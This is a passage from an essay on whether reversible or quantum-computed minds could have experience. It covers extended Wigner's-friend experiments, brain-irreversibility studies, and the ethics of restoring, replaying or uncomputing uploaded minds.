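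A defender of irreversible records might also give up Physical Supervenience. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, notes that all our evidence linking minds to brains is also consistent with experience depending on the after-effects of brain activity. These include tiny disturbances of the electromagnetic field, some of which travel into space forever, so an experience would have no bounded location. This resembles Aaronson's appeal to escaping light, but Kent presents his idea as a possibility that the evidence leaves open, and admits that it may seem fantastic.

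Wiseman and colleagues wanted an experiment that people could plausibly perform within decades if current trends in technology continue. Kent says the computing resources they estimate it would need are far beyond present technology, but may eventually be available. The emulation imagined earlier erased 10¹⁸ bits a second. By a rough calculation, running it reversibly for one second while keeping its whole history would take about 10¹⁸ quantum bits for the history alone, and many more to protect them from errors. The IBM processor that Laux and Cavalcanti used has 156 quantum bits.

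### One Charlie or two

The proof assumes that Charlie has a single result, c. Kent argues that Wiseman and colleagues haven't ruled out that there are two Charlies for part of the experiment. Perhaps one person enters the laboratory, two exist after he looks at the quantum bit, and one remains after Alice asks her question or reverses him. One of the two would have seen +1 and the other −1, and both observations would be absolutely real.

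This happens in every run, whatever Alice and Bob choose, so there is no single c to compare with their results, and the proof fails. The remaining assumptions then rule out only signals that travel faster than light, which quantum theory already forbids. An experiment could therefore violate the inequality even if all four metaphysical assumptions were true.

In Kent's example, Charlie splits but Alice and Bob don't, so Kent isn't describing the many-worlds interpretation. He compares the split to a scanner making a perfect copy of someone, after which it is natural to say there are two people. He thinks the split could also happen in some theories with only one world. In these theories, a map of where matter is would show two overlapping copies of the friend during the experiment, each with half the normal density. Kent sees no obvious reason why someone at half density should be unconscious.

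A difficulty is that in such theories, outcomes that didn't occur often leave extremely faint traces, and it would be absurd to count a faint person in every trace. He suggests that a person who is faint enough would disappear into the background noise, so a theory of consciousness needn't count them.

Kent would repair the theorem by adding the assumption that a conscious observer never has more than one conscious successor at any later time. This is much like Andrew Knight's premise about identity, and copying cases give us a reason to doubt both. If Kent's picture is right, two Charlies each had an experience during the observation that Alice undoes, and neither remembers his afterwards.

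### Thoughts and conscious thoughts

Wiseman and colleagues refer to "thoughts" rather than "consciousness" because they don't want to argue about what consciousness means or whether a machine can have it. They defend Ego Absolutism partly by agreeing with Descartes that people can be surer of their own thoughts than of anything else.

Kent replies that this is true only of conscious thoughts. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can point to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Their behaviour shows that they have taken in the information, but they don't have Descartes's kind of certainty about it. If unconscious states count as thoughts, there is no special reason to consider every thought absolutely real. Friendliness then becomes doubtful too, because an AI might match a human being with unconscious thoughts alone.

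Kent would therefore restate the assumptions in terms of conscious thought. He thinks the best experiment would use a friend that is conscious of its result, according to an empirically supported theory of consciousness.

This is a sensible correction, but it limits what we could learn from the experiment about reversible minds. No theory of consciousness has enough support for us to decide whether QUALL-E would be conscious. A functionalist and someone who thinks consciousness requires irreversible records would expect the same results. But if the experiment violated the inequality, the functionalist might give up Ego Absolutism, while the other could say that QUALL-E had never been conscious.

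Laux and Cavalcanti point out that the violation might not appear once the friend is sophisticated enough, even on excellent hardware. That outcome would be more informative, since it would suggest that new physics applies to observers, as Wigner believed.

### Whether the friend should be afraid

Evans asks whether anyone could reverse an agent who has experiences, and whether the agent should care about what happens to her before the reversal. He starts from the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell's work on patients who know that a drug will make them forget an operation. Carbonell argues that such a patient should fear the pain as much as she would without the drug. During the operation, the patient will remember her earlier self and be psychologically continuous with her, and forgetting the operation later can't change that.

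Evans applies this to a friend who learns that, if her measurement gives a certain result, someone will torture her for a fixed time and then reverse the whole laboratory. He concludes that she would be right to be afraid, because her connection to the person who suffers is the same whether or not a reversal follows.

The argument is convincing if she will be conscious inside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that she will be. If experience requires irreversible records, nobody in the laboratory will be in pain, though she might reasonably fear that this theory is wrong.

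Evans thinks reversal is far more drastic than amnesia, because it leaves no record in the laboratory of what happened there. The friend has not even aged when she comes out. Evans doubts that she counts as an agent if nothing she does can affect the world outside. Deutsch's note is a small counterexample, and the register in the computing protocol is a better one, because in both cases something the friend did remains after the reversal.

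Evans also finds, but doesn't resolve, a conflict between reversing the friend and supposing that she measured anything. Making a record seems to require an increase in entropy, but unitary evolution doesn't increase the entropy of the laboratory as a whole. If measurement is irreversible by definition, either the laboratory can't be reversed once she has measured something, or she never really measured it.

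The point about entropy can be answered, because the entropy of the parts can rise while that of the whole stays the same. After the friend looks at her quantum bit, she and the bit are together in one exactly specified state, with zero entropy. But her memory considered alone is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so it has one bit of entropy, and so does the quantum bit. She therefore has an internal record that somebody can still reverse.

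Ring calls the reversible process "observational entanglement" and reserves "measurement" for cases in which information has been lost or the state has collapsed. This removes the verbal contradiction of a reversible measurement, but it doesn't settle whether observational entanglement is enough for the friend to see something.

### Agents made of a few quantum bits

Laux and Cavalcanti tested the inequality on ibm_marrakesh, an IBM quantum processor, using friends that act on what they record. The simplest friend, the reflex agent, copies its quantum bit into memory and switches on another bit if the memory holds 1. The guessing agent measures its quantum bit, predicts the result of a second measurement after a known rotation, and then makes that measurement. The second result has a 3/4 chance of matching the first, so the agent guesses that they will match.

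The betting agent bets that its second result will be 1, and a winning bet pays out 1 unit of money. The stake must be at least the probability of winning, so the agent stakes 1/4 if its first result was 0 and 3/4 if it was 1. Another agent plays the same game but always stakes 3/4. Neither agent calculates odds, because the experimenters worked out the policy beforehand and built it into the gates.

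With Alice's setting 2, the processor runs all of the agent's gates backwards, which undoes the prediction or bet as well as the observation. Laux and Cavalcanti exclude these runs when they score the agents, because no completed bet remains.

| Agent | Measured S, with standard error | Two-bit gates when Alice reverses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.465 ± 0.009 | 5 |
| Guessing | 0.435 ± 0.013 | 7 |
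| Always stakes 3/4 | 0.378 ± 0.019 | 7 |
| Betting | 0.306 ± 0.012 | 9 |

Each value is an average over 10 runs of 10,000 circuit executions each. All four values are well above the limit of 0 and well below the ideal maximum of 0.828. Alice sometimes misreads Charlie's memory, which raises the limit by four times the error rate. For the betting agent, the estimated error rate was about 1.7 per cent, so the limit rises only to about 0.07.

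Ordinary hardware errors are enough to explain why S fell as the agents became more sophisticated, since more complex agents need more gates. Laux and Cavalcanti can't completely rule out another cause, because complexity and gate count increased together. But the agent that always stakes 3/4, regardless of what it observed, scored lower than the guessing agent, which had the same number of gates. This is only weak evidence against sophistication as the explanation, because the two agents used different parts of the chip.

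The experiment has several loopholes. Alice and Bob would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to rule out any signal between them during the longest circuit, but both were on one chip. The same chip generated their supposedly free choices, so the choices may not have been independent of everything else that affected the results.

The experiment falls furthest short in its version of the friend, a betting agent whose entire memory is two quantum bits. Laux and Cavalcanti don't claim that this agent meets the assumptions of the 2023 theorem. The experiment shows that a machine can record a result, act on it and then undo both without destroying the interference, but circuits this small provide no evidence for or against subjective experience.

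### Isolating a cat and isolating a computer

Steane doubts that anybody could do the same with something like a cat. He imagines a 4-kilogram cat in a superposition of two places 10 centimetres apart for one second. To detect the superposition, experimenters must know its phase, the quantity that determines whether the two alternatives reinforce or cancel each other. Gravity shifts the phase by

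mgΔxt/ħ,

where m is the cat's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, Δx the distance, t the time and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. If g changed by only about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared, reinforcement would turn into cancellation.

The gas around the cat is even more sensitive. Its molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small difference in their motion. A change in g of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ metres per second squared would noticeably alter the motion after about 50 collisions, or roughly ten nanoseconds. Moving a hydrogen atom on the other side of the Milky Way by a nanometre would be enough to cause this.

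Experimenters might try to hold the gravitational field steady, but Steane points out that an instrument sensitive enough to do so would also respond to the cat's gravity, and so become part of the system they needed to isolate. They would also have to deal with electric and magnetic noise and radiation, and then reverse the motion of about 10²⁶ water molecules. Steane objects when physicists call all this a technical difficulty, because without an agreed theory of quantum gravity, nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow such a reversal.

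These reasons apply equally to a human friend, but much less to a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Suppose the 0 and 1 of a quantum bit differ only in the position of one electron, by 100 nanometres. By the same formula, g would have to change by about 3,600 metres per second squared, several hundred times the earth's gravity, to spoil the interference within a second. A large memory is more sensitive, because its superposed states can differ in a huge number of bits. But the computer keeps checking small groups of bits and corrects slight errors before they build up, whereas a gas magnifies them.

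Some of Steane's doubts remain. He mentions a proposal by the physicist Nicolas Gisin and co-workers that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information. If such a limit, or some unknown effect of gravity, makes quantum theory fail for large systems, engineers may never build a computer big enough to run QUALL-E.

Error correction also seems relevant to irreversible records. Evans notes that a quantum computer needs an irreversible connection to a low-entropy system that removes its errors, and he leaves open whether this counts as leaving a record. It does leave a record of the errors, but fault tolerance keeps the computer's data out of that record. No information about the friend's thoughts escapes with the heat, so she still fails Aaronson's condition.

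## What brain measurements show about irreversibility

Nobody can yet reverse an observer, but neuroscientists can compare conscious and unconscious brains. If experience depends on irreversibility, brain activity might look more reversible in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, and several research groups have reported that it does. However, these studies measure irreversibility in recorded signals, and a reversible machine can also produce signals that look irreversible.

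### Playing a recording backwards

Researchers measure irreversibility in brain recordings by comparing how often each pattern occurs when the signal is played forwards and backwards. A larger difference means a more irreversible signal, just as a film of a dripping tap looks different in reverse while a film of a swinging pendulum looks much the same.

Suppose a brain has only three states, A, B and C, and changes state at every step. It moves round the cycle A→B→C→A with probability 3/4, and the other way with probability 1/4. In 1,200 steps, the average counts are:

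| Transitions | Recording | Same recording played backwards |
|---|---|---|
| A→B, B→C, C→A | 300 each | 100 each |
| B→A, C→B, A→C | 100 each | 300 each |

A system obeys detailed balance if every transition is as common as its reverse. This brain breaks detailed balance because it goes from A to B three times as often as from B to A, and the same ratio holds for B to C and C to A. If you watched a recording of it going from A to B to C and back to A, the odds would be 27 to 1 that the recording was running forwards.

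The usual measure of this asymmetry is

Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the fraction of all steps that go from state i to state j. Here the fractions are 1/4 in one direction and 1/12 in the other, so the total is about 0.79 bits per step. If both directions were equally likely, it would be 0. Researchers call this quantity entropy production, although they calculate it from the recording and not from any heat.

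The result depends on how finely the recording distinguishes states. A scanner that couldn't tell B from C would show 400 departures from A and 400 returns, and the measure would be 0. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues, 2020) explains that merging states can lower the measured value but never raise it, so a coarse recording gives a minimum for the true value.

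The neuroscientist Gustavo Deco and colleagues developed another method, which compares pairs of brain regions. It correlates the activity of region x with that of region y a moment later, then repeats the calculation with both signals reversed in time. If x tends to lead y, the two correlations differ. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* gives the formulas.

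### Tasks, sleep and anaesthesia

Lynn and colleagues analysed functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, from 590 healthy adults. They grouped the activity of 100 regions of the cortex into eight states and counted the transitions between scans taken 0.72 seconds apart. Entropy production was above the noise level at rest and in all seven tasks. It was 20 times higher when people moved on cue than when they lay still. In a memory test, it was twice as high in the harder version as in the easier one, although people pressed buttons equally often in both. Shuffling the order of the scans made the net flows between states vanish.

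Sanz Perl, Bocaccio and colleagues (2020), in *Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, compared conscious and unconscious monkeys using 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Entropy production was lower in deep sleep and under three anaesthetic treatments than in wakefulness. The samples were small, with two animals for sleep, two each for propofol and ketamine, and four for ketamine combined with medetomidine. A second measure, the curl of the flow between states, is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, it also showed that unconscious brains were closer to equilibrium, but according to the results section, it was larger in every unconscious state except propofol anaesthesia.

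Sanz Perl and colleagues fitted computer models to human brain scans and used the models to generate much longer signals for each of 15 people. Entropy production was lower than in wakefulness during the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep and under propofol sedation, but not during the lightest stage of sleep. *Entropy production of Multivariate Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes correlates with consciousness levels* (2022) used a different model and also found that entropy production fell as sleep deepened, although the thalamus and some visual areas stayed highly irreversible.

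de la Fuente, Zamberlan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal irreversibility of neural dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, trained artificial neural networks to tell monkey brain recordings from the same recordings played backwards. The networks did this very accurately for waking monkeys, and less accurately for monkeys in deep sleep or under ketamine.

In *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry*, G-Guzmán, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to patients with impaired consciousness. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* gives figures for such patients and for sleepers, based on ten runs of a computer model of each person's brain.

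| Group | Mean irreversibility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Unresponsive patients | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Sleep study, awake | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Sleep study, deep sleep | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The averages fall in the expected order within each study, but the spread in every group is about as large as the average. The healthy controls also score closer to the deep sleepers than to the awake participants in the sleep study. A doctor can't use such a score to determine whether a particular patient is conscious.

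### Where the pattern breaks down

Lynn and colleagues found that the brains of people resting in a scanner nearly obey detailed balance, even though these people are fully conscious. The departure from detailed balance is 20 times larger when they move their fingers, but nobody would say that their consciousness increases by the same factor.

Some other groups have low scores even while awake. The review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) lists psychedelic drugs, sleep and anaesthesia as reducing irreversibility, though people who take psychedelics often describe unusually vivid experiences. *Temporal Irreversibility of Large-Scale Brain Dynamics in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports lower irreversibility in patients with the disease. In *Time Irreversibility of Resting-State Activity in the Healthy Brain and Pathology*, Zanin, Güntekin and colleagues (2020) used scalp electrodes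 and found lower irreversibility in 14 people with schizophrenia than in 14 people without it.

Epilepsy is a harder case because many seizures take away consciousness, yet Zanin and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found more irreversibility during seizures. In their own data, the difference in irreversibility between seizures and normal activity changed sign when they filtered out the higher frequencies.

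Estimates of irreversibility also depend on the method. Fu, Dobson and colleagues (2026) treated a car as the organism in a playful paper, *In-vivo entropy production of A. subaru*, and recorded its speed and engine revolutions for 324 minutes. Six methods of estimating entropy production gave values between 0.02 and 0.8 bits per second for the same drive. Mosam and De Giuli (2026), in *Entangled criticality and irreversibility in random Markov dynamics*, found that signs of irreversibility in their models are hard to separate from signs that a system is close to a critical point, where disturbances take a long time to die away. A change in brain recordings could therefore reflect a change in irreversibility or in closeness to a critical point.

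"Reversible" can also mean that a brain retraces the same path when it regains consciousness as when it loses it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in rats under propofol in *Brain dynamics exhibit scale-dependent reversibility during consciousness transitions*. Local activity largely retraced its path, but the organisation of the brain as a whole did not. These results don't show whether a recording of brain activity looks the same when played backwards.

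The simplest interpretation of all these results is that the measures reflect how strongly some brain regions drive others. *LSD flattens the hierarchy of directed information flow in fast whole-brain dynamics* equates the irreversibility it measures with asymmetry in directed connectivity. Such driving often weakens when people lose consciousness, as a functionalist would expect if experience depends on how the brain's parts affect one another.

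### One-way signals from a reversible machine

A reversible computer can reproduce the signal of the three-state brain exactly. The states are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the machine reads two new bits at each step from a long tape of random bits. If both are 1, it moves back one state. Otherwise it moves forward one, with 0 following 2. Both bits are 1 a quarter of the time, so the signal again has an entropy production of 0.79 bits per step. But the machine never erases the bits it has read, so an operator can recover any earlier state by going back along the tape and reversing each move.

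The same holds for the simulated woman. A reversible version of her program takes her simulated neurons through the same steps as the original, so recordings of their activity, timed by the simulation's own clock, have the same statistics in both versions. If she fell into a deep sleep, her simulated signals would become more reversible, but the reversibility of the hardware would not change.

| Machine | What it simulates | Are the signals one-way? | Does the machine give off heat? |
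|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | Waking brain | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chip | Three states, both directions equally likely | No | Yes |
| Ideal reversible hardware | Waking brain | Yes | No |
| Ideal reversible hardware | Three states, both directions equally likely | No | No |

Computers can produce one-way signals of this kind without anyone concluding that the computers are awake. Lynn and colleagues simulated 100 simple units that influenced one another unequally, and found loops of flow like those in the brain scans. Sanz Perl and colleagues also got their human results from simulated signals.

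Fu and colleagues state the rule that a system with irreversibility Σ must use power of at least kTΣ, but this does not rule out a machine that produces one-way signals without using energy. The rule applies to systems in a steady state that their surroundings constantly jostle, and it assumes that reversing a recording means reversing only the order of positions. The earth has gone round the sun in one direction for billions of years, so a film of its orbit is easy to tell from the reversed film, yet the motion produces almost no entropy. Reversing the orbit properly also requires reversing the earth's velocity, and the backward orbit is then just as natural as the forward one. For the same reason, the rule does not apply to an ideal computer whose parts coast like billiard balls. A reversible computer that relies on thermal jostling needs a push to make progress, but it can use less energy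 per step by running more slowly.

Even where the rule applies, it requires very little power. The minimum for the car is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ watts, while its engine burned fuel at about 70,000 watts.

The measure also gives a forward run and a backward run the same score. When the operator uncomputes the woman's hour, her simulated signals play in reverse. This swaps i and j in the formula, which only changes the order of its terms. If a high score were enough for consciousness, she would also be conscious while the hour is being uncomputed.

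The sleep studies also don't test whether experience requires irreversible records, because the conscious and unconscious brains they compare both leave such records. Sanz Perl and colleagues point out that an unconscious brain can look close to equilibrium on a large scale while its cells remain far from it. An anaesthetised brain still gives off heat, and some of the traces it leaves escape into space. Aaronson can accept this because he never claimed that such records were sufficient for consciousness.

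### Twenty watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Landauer's limit at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Nobody knows how many bits a brain erases. If it erased 10¹⁸ bits per second, the rate assumed earlier for an emulation, the minimum power required would be about 0.003 watts, and the brain would be using about 7,000 times that.

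A single nerve impulse takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules, according to figures that Fu and colleagues collected. That is enough energy to erase about 3 billion bits at Landauer's limit. The irreversibility that researchers could detect in the timing of impulses accounts for only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per impulse, roughly 8 orders of magnitude less.

Brains are therefore very far from reversible, but so are ordinary computers, which Earley estimated to operate at around 10⁸ times the limit. Wasted energy therefore can't explain why a brain would have experience and an emulation on an ordinary chip would not. The brain's waste also doesn't show that experience requires it. Old light bulbs turned most of their electricity into heat, and engineers later produced the same light with far less heat.

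Fu and colleagues suggest the better question of why evolution hasn't removed the wasted energy. Neurons must work quickly and reliably, and they spend much of their energy pumping ions back across their membranes after each signal. These are good reasons for a living brain to give off heat, and none of them involves experience.

### Noise in channels and synapses

The measurements so far concern whether brain signals run in only one direction in time. Aaronson's view also depends on whether microscopic fluctuations affect what a person does in ways that no harmless scan could capture.

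Neurons are noisy. Heat makes ion channels, the protein pores in their membranes, open and close at unpredictable moments. At a synapse, where one neuron signals to the next, an impulse sometimes fails to release any chemical messenger.

How much this matters depends on the number of channels. Suppose each channel in a patch of membrane has an independent 10 per cent chance of being open. With 10,000 channels, about 1,000 will be open, typically give or take 30, a variation of 3 per cent. With only 100 channels, about 10 will be open, give or take 3, a variation of 30 per cent. If a neuron is on the verge of firing, a few channels can determine whether it does, and its impulse may then affect many other neurons. Noise could plausibly change the outcome of a close decision in this way.

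That wouldn't be enough for Aaronson, because an emulation with a clean digital abstraction layer can still use random numbers with the same probabilities as the channels. The probabilities themselves would have to depend on details that nobody could read without destroying the brain.

The irreversibility studies don't support this. Each region in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so the scans can't show what individual channels do. Irreversibility also tends to be stronger in waking brains, while random noise tends to weaken or hide it. In the simulation by Lynn and colleagues, the loops of flow became weak when random fluctuations dominated, and Zanin and colleagues think noise is probably why they couldn't reliably detect irreversibility in short recordings.

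A more useful experiment would apply the same current to a neuron 1,000 times and record when it fired. If a model based only on the number and types of the neuron's ion channels predicted the spread of firing times, the exact state of each channel would be adding only ordinary noise. If neurons that matched in every measurable detail had persistently different odds of firing, something hidden would be affecting them.

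Aaronson's imagined test, in which harmless scans produce copies that predict the originals, could begin with a small animal. If the copy's predictions closely matched the animal's behavior over many trials, that would be strong evidence of a readable layer. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence against one, because the model might be poor or the scan might have missed some ordinary chemical detail. A gentler method might one day read that detail, even if today's microscopes can record it only by slicing the brain.

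## What follows for uploaded and simulated minds

Nobody knows whether brains have a readable layer, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If engineers build an emulation before the dispute about experience is resolved, they will have to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it feels anything.

### Five uploads

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. The table gives four views on whether an upload has experience in each of five situations.

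| Case | Irreversible records and no readable layer | Irreversible records alone | Functionalism | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on ordinary hardware | No | Possibly | Yes | Hardly any |
| Restored from a backup after a bad hour | No, so nobody had a bad hour | Possibly, and the hour still counts | Yes, and the hour still counts | Hardly any |
| Replayed exactly | No | Possibly, on each run | Yes, but the number of experiences is disputed | Hardly any |
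| Runs on ideal reversible hardware that routinely uncomputes | No | No | Yes on forward runs, disputed on backward runs | Depends on the wiring |
| Kept coherent on a quantum computer | No | No | Yes | Depends on the wiring |

The first view is the full condition Aaronson explored. Every upload in the table fails it, because each is either a program that someone could copy and predict or a quantum computation that someone could reverse.

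If irreversible records are required but a readable layer is allowed, ordinary hardware does not rule out experience, because it leaves irreversible traces as heat. Reloading a backup doesn't recover that heat, and each replay produces more. Ideal reversible hardware and a perfectly isolated quantum computer leave no such traces. The entries are marked "possibly" because records are only a necessary condition.

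Functionalists attribute experience to all five uploads if the emulation is detailed enough. They disagree about whether two identical runs contain one experience or two, and about whether a backward run contains any. In integrated information theory, experience depends on the hardware, so a standard processor scores close to zero whatever program it runs. A reversible or quantum machine with a different design might score higher.

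Routine uncomputing need not interrupt an upload's life. With Bennett's segmented method, the simulated woman would remember her day normally and notice nothing while the machine cleared its history. But the method runs every step four times. If every run contains her experience, a ten-minute headache would involve forty minutes of pain, although she would remember only ten.

If the full condition is right, a company that uploads you by scanning and destroying your brain has killed you, and the resulting program feels nothing, even if it says it is happy with the service. People could still build such programs, and Aaronson uses Nick Bostrom's phrase "like Disneyland with no kids" to describe a future full of uploads without experience.

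### Which of these machines exist

The first three cases need only an emulation running on an existing kind of computer. The fourth needs reversible hardware. When Frank reviewed the field in 2018, engineers had built only early forms of this hardware, and he described all conventional computers as irreversible.

Much of the early work used adiabatic circuits, which move electric charge gradually so that, in principle, each step turns only a small fraction of the signal's energy into heat. At MIT, Saed Younis showed that such circuits could carry out sequences of reversible logic operations. Carlin Vieri, Frank and other students then designed several fully reversible processors to prove that the idea could work. Russian and Japanese researchers developed reversible superconducting devices.

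Progress slowed because ordinary chips kept improving through the 1990s and early 2000s. A reversible chip would have had to compete with the ordinary chips on sale when it was ready, and few funders wanted to take that risk. Frank also found that most circuits described as adiabatic weren't fully adiabatic, so they wasted more energy than necessary.

He argues that reversible computing is the only way to keep improving the energy efficiency of general-purpose computers indefinitely. If so, operators of uploads would have a financial reason to use it. The emulation described earlier would use about 290 kilowatt-hours per simulated hour on conventional hardware. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $29 an hour, more than many people earn. Operators might then uncompute minds to save electricity, without intending to undo anything that happened to them.

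### Killing and "untorture"

Aaronson recognised that his proposal might sound deeply immoral, because it would imply that killing or torturing an upload was fine even if the upload behaved exactly like a human and begged for its life.

He answers that these words lose their usual meaning when nothing irreversible happens. If the upload is an ordinary program, you can restore it from a backup after killing it. You could also rewind the torture and "uncompute" it, or, as he puts it, "untorture" the victim. If the upload is a quantum computation, you can apply the inverse of whatever operation killed it. He concludes that only irreversible systems allow moral acts with irreversible consequences.

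He came to this argument because he worried about prejudice. If billions of people simulated a brain by passing slips of paper, he thought he had no more right to doubt that the resulting mind was conscious than to doubt that a black person was. Then he realised that the people could undo anything terrible that happened to that mind by passing their slips in reverse. Nobody can do this for a human victim, so he had found a morally relevant difference that didn't depend on what the mind was made of.

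This may show that some harms to an upload are easier to repair, but not that the upload feels nothing. Aaronson anticipated the objection that he was deriving facts about consciousness from moral considerations. He replied that although questions about which things are conscious look factual, they may really be about what we should value.

David C, a commenter on the talk, found this hard to apply to himself, because "Am I conscious?" seemed to him a factual question with an obvious answer. His objection is good, and it applies to other people too. If the simulated woman is in pain, that is a fact for her, and the operator can't change it by adopting different values.

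David C also asked whether aliens who had no readable layer themselves, but could copy, predict and rewind Aaronson, would owe him any moral concern. Aaronson said they wouldn't. He imagined telling them to euthanise him if it suited their plans, but perhaps to keep a backup in case he could be useful later.

The moral argument goes wrong by making the acceptability of torture depend on whether a backup survives. An operator might torture the simulated woman for an hour, intending to restore her from a backup, only for the disk holding the backup to fail after half an hour. The argument implies that this failure turns a harmless procedure into an atrocity, even though nothing about the woman or her treatment has changed.

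The same failure matters a great deal if the operator is about to delete her, because deletion would end her life if there is no backup and only interrupt it if there is one. The argument is therefore a much better account of killing than of torture.

### What a backup can repair

If the machine backs up the woman every midnight and somebody deletes her at 6 p.m., she loses 18 hours when she is restored. She keeps her friendships, plans and nearly all her memories, which are much of what she would have lost by dying. This assumes that the restored woman is the same person, or that having such a successor is nearly as good as surviving. Someone who rejects both assumptions will think that the backup doesn't save her, although it comforts her friends.

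Aaronson points out that people with backups could jump off a bridge just to see what it was like. The backup would save them from permanent death, but it wouldn't make the fall less frightening or the landing less painful.

Restoring someone can also do harm. If the latest backup were ten years old, restoring the woman would bring back somebody who had never met her closest friends, and would end the life of the person who had. Erasing a single hour would be a much smaller loss of the same kind, though it would matter more if she had spent that hour falling in love or solving a problem that had troubled her for years.

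Resuna, another commenter, asked what happens if someone runs a mind many times from slightly different starting states and keeps only the best result. An operator could run a hundred versions of the woman's Monday and keep the happiest. She would remember a lovely day and might sincerely say that the operator treats her well. If emulations have experience, the other 99 versions of her also lived through that Monday, and some may have been miserable.

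Suffering is bad for the person while it lasts, and restoring her afterwards doesn't change what it was like. Luke Somers, who proposed the thought experiment about Alice and her Room, made a similar point about observers on a quantum computer who are later reversed. He wrote that if they later die, that doesn't mean they never existed.

A restored victim avoids the aftermath of torture, such as nightmares and fear of the operator. This is a real benefit, and she might choose restoration for herself. But if nobody asks her, restoration also leaves her unable to complain, warn others or refuse the next time.

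Someone who could reverse an upload might be able to fabricate its memories as well as erase them. Steane notes that in quantum experiments on observers, a measurement invasive enough to erase an observer's memory perfectly could also fabricate one, so that an observer who saw a coin land tails might later remember heads. Anyone with this power over a person would control what she can know about her own life, which would be troubling even if she were never in pain.

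A discussion of Aaronson's talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, includes a less violent example. An emulated person sits in a room with written instructions to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Once the person writes the proof, the operator records it and reverses the simulation. Another participant objected that recording the proof is itself irreversible, so the process could never be completely undone.

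Bennett's copying step partly answers this. The operator can copy the proof and still return the rest of the machine to its starting state, unless the emulation is in a superposition of writing different proofs. The operator then has the proof, but the mathematician has no memory of having solved the problem. On a functionalist view, somebody may have worked for years without pay or credit, and the operator could make the same person do it again with another problem.

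### Schrödinger's cat and the ethics board

Aaronson sees no cruelty in the Schrödinger's cat experiment, though physicists who discuss it often joke that no ethics board would approve it. He reasons that experimenters who could prove the cat was in a superposition could also revive it.

Steane gives an operation that would make the test possible. Writing |A⟩ for the alive state and |D⟩ for the dead one, it changes them as follows:

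|A⟩ → (|A⟩ + |D⟩)/√2

|D⟩ → (|A⟩ − |D⟩)/√2

If the cat starts in the superposition (|A⟩ + |D⟩)/√2, the two contributions to |D⟩ cancel, so the experimenters always find it alive. If the poison had instead definitely killed or spared the cat, they would find it alive only half the time. Repeating the experiment would therefore reveal whether the cat had been in a superposition.

The operation could also revive a cat that was definitely dead. Each attempt would have a 50% chance of success, so the chance that the cat was still dead after ten attempts would be 1 in 1,024. So if quantum theory applies to cats and the experimenters have this device, Aaronson is right that nobody needs to end up with a dead cat.

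Steane thinks the same result illustrates how difficult the experiment would be, and he leaves open whether the laws of physics allow it. Without the device, someone who puts a cat in the box has a 50 per cent chance of killing it, so the ethics board should refuse permission.

Even with the device, the board should ask whether the poison hurts the cat. Under Aaronson's condition, a cat that somebody could reverse feels nothing. But if experimenters could reverse an ordinary cat just by isolating it, it would be more reasonable to give up the condition than to conclude that the cat feels nothing, as with the mirrors around the earth. The experimenters then couldn't rule out that the cat had suffered, even if they could guarantee to return it alive.

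### Counting a painful hour and its reversal

If an operator tortures the simulated woman for an hour on ideal reversible hardware and then uncomputes the hour by running it backward, there may have been zero, one or two painful episodes. The count is zero if reversible minds have no experience, or if undoing an experience means it never happened. It is one if only the forward run was painful, or if both runs share a single experience, and two if the backward run was also painful and counts separately.

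Someone who is unsure can assign a credence, or degree of belief, to each possibility. The credences in this table are invented for illustration.

| Possibility | Credence | Painful hours if left alone | Painful hours if uncomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman has no experience | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| She has experience, but undoing it means it never happened | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Undoing it adds no further painful episode | 35% | 1 | 1 |
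| The backward run adds a second painful episode | 15% | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected total** | | **0.60** | **0.65** |

The expected amount of pain is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.60 hours if the operator leaves the hour alone, and 0.35 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.65 hours if the operator uncomputes it. Uncomputing the hour to undo the woman's torture therefore adds three minutes to the expected total.

Only the 10 per cent and the 15 per cent affect this comparison. Uncomputing helps if you think running the computation backward is more likely to remove the pain than to repeat it. The probability that the woman has no experience at all doesn't matter, because in that case neither choice causes any pain.

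These figures leave out the pain of remembering. The operator could spare her that by reloading a saved state instead of running the hour backwards. The expected total would stay at 0.60 hours, because reloading leaves traces of the torture in the machine's waste heat and involves no backward run. On these credences, running the hour backwards is worse than reloading, even though it erases the hour more thoroughly.

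If the operator does not torture her, the expected suffering is zero. A 40 per cent chance that she feels nothing is a poor justification for torturing her when there is a 60 per cent chance that she feels it, especially if the operator could do the same to a million copies.

### Finding out whether something would hurt

A government could use a realistic simulation to find out whether a policy would cause suffering, but if simulated people have experience, running it might cause the suffering the government wanted to avoid. Stephen, a commenter on the talk, wanted to prevent this by querying the simulation as a Vaidman brain, so the government could learn of the suffering while hardly ever running the simulation.

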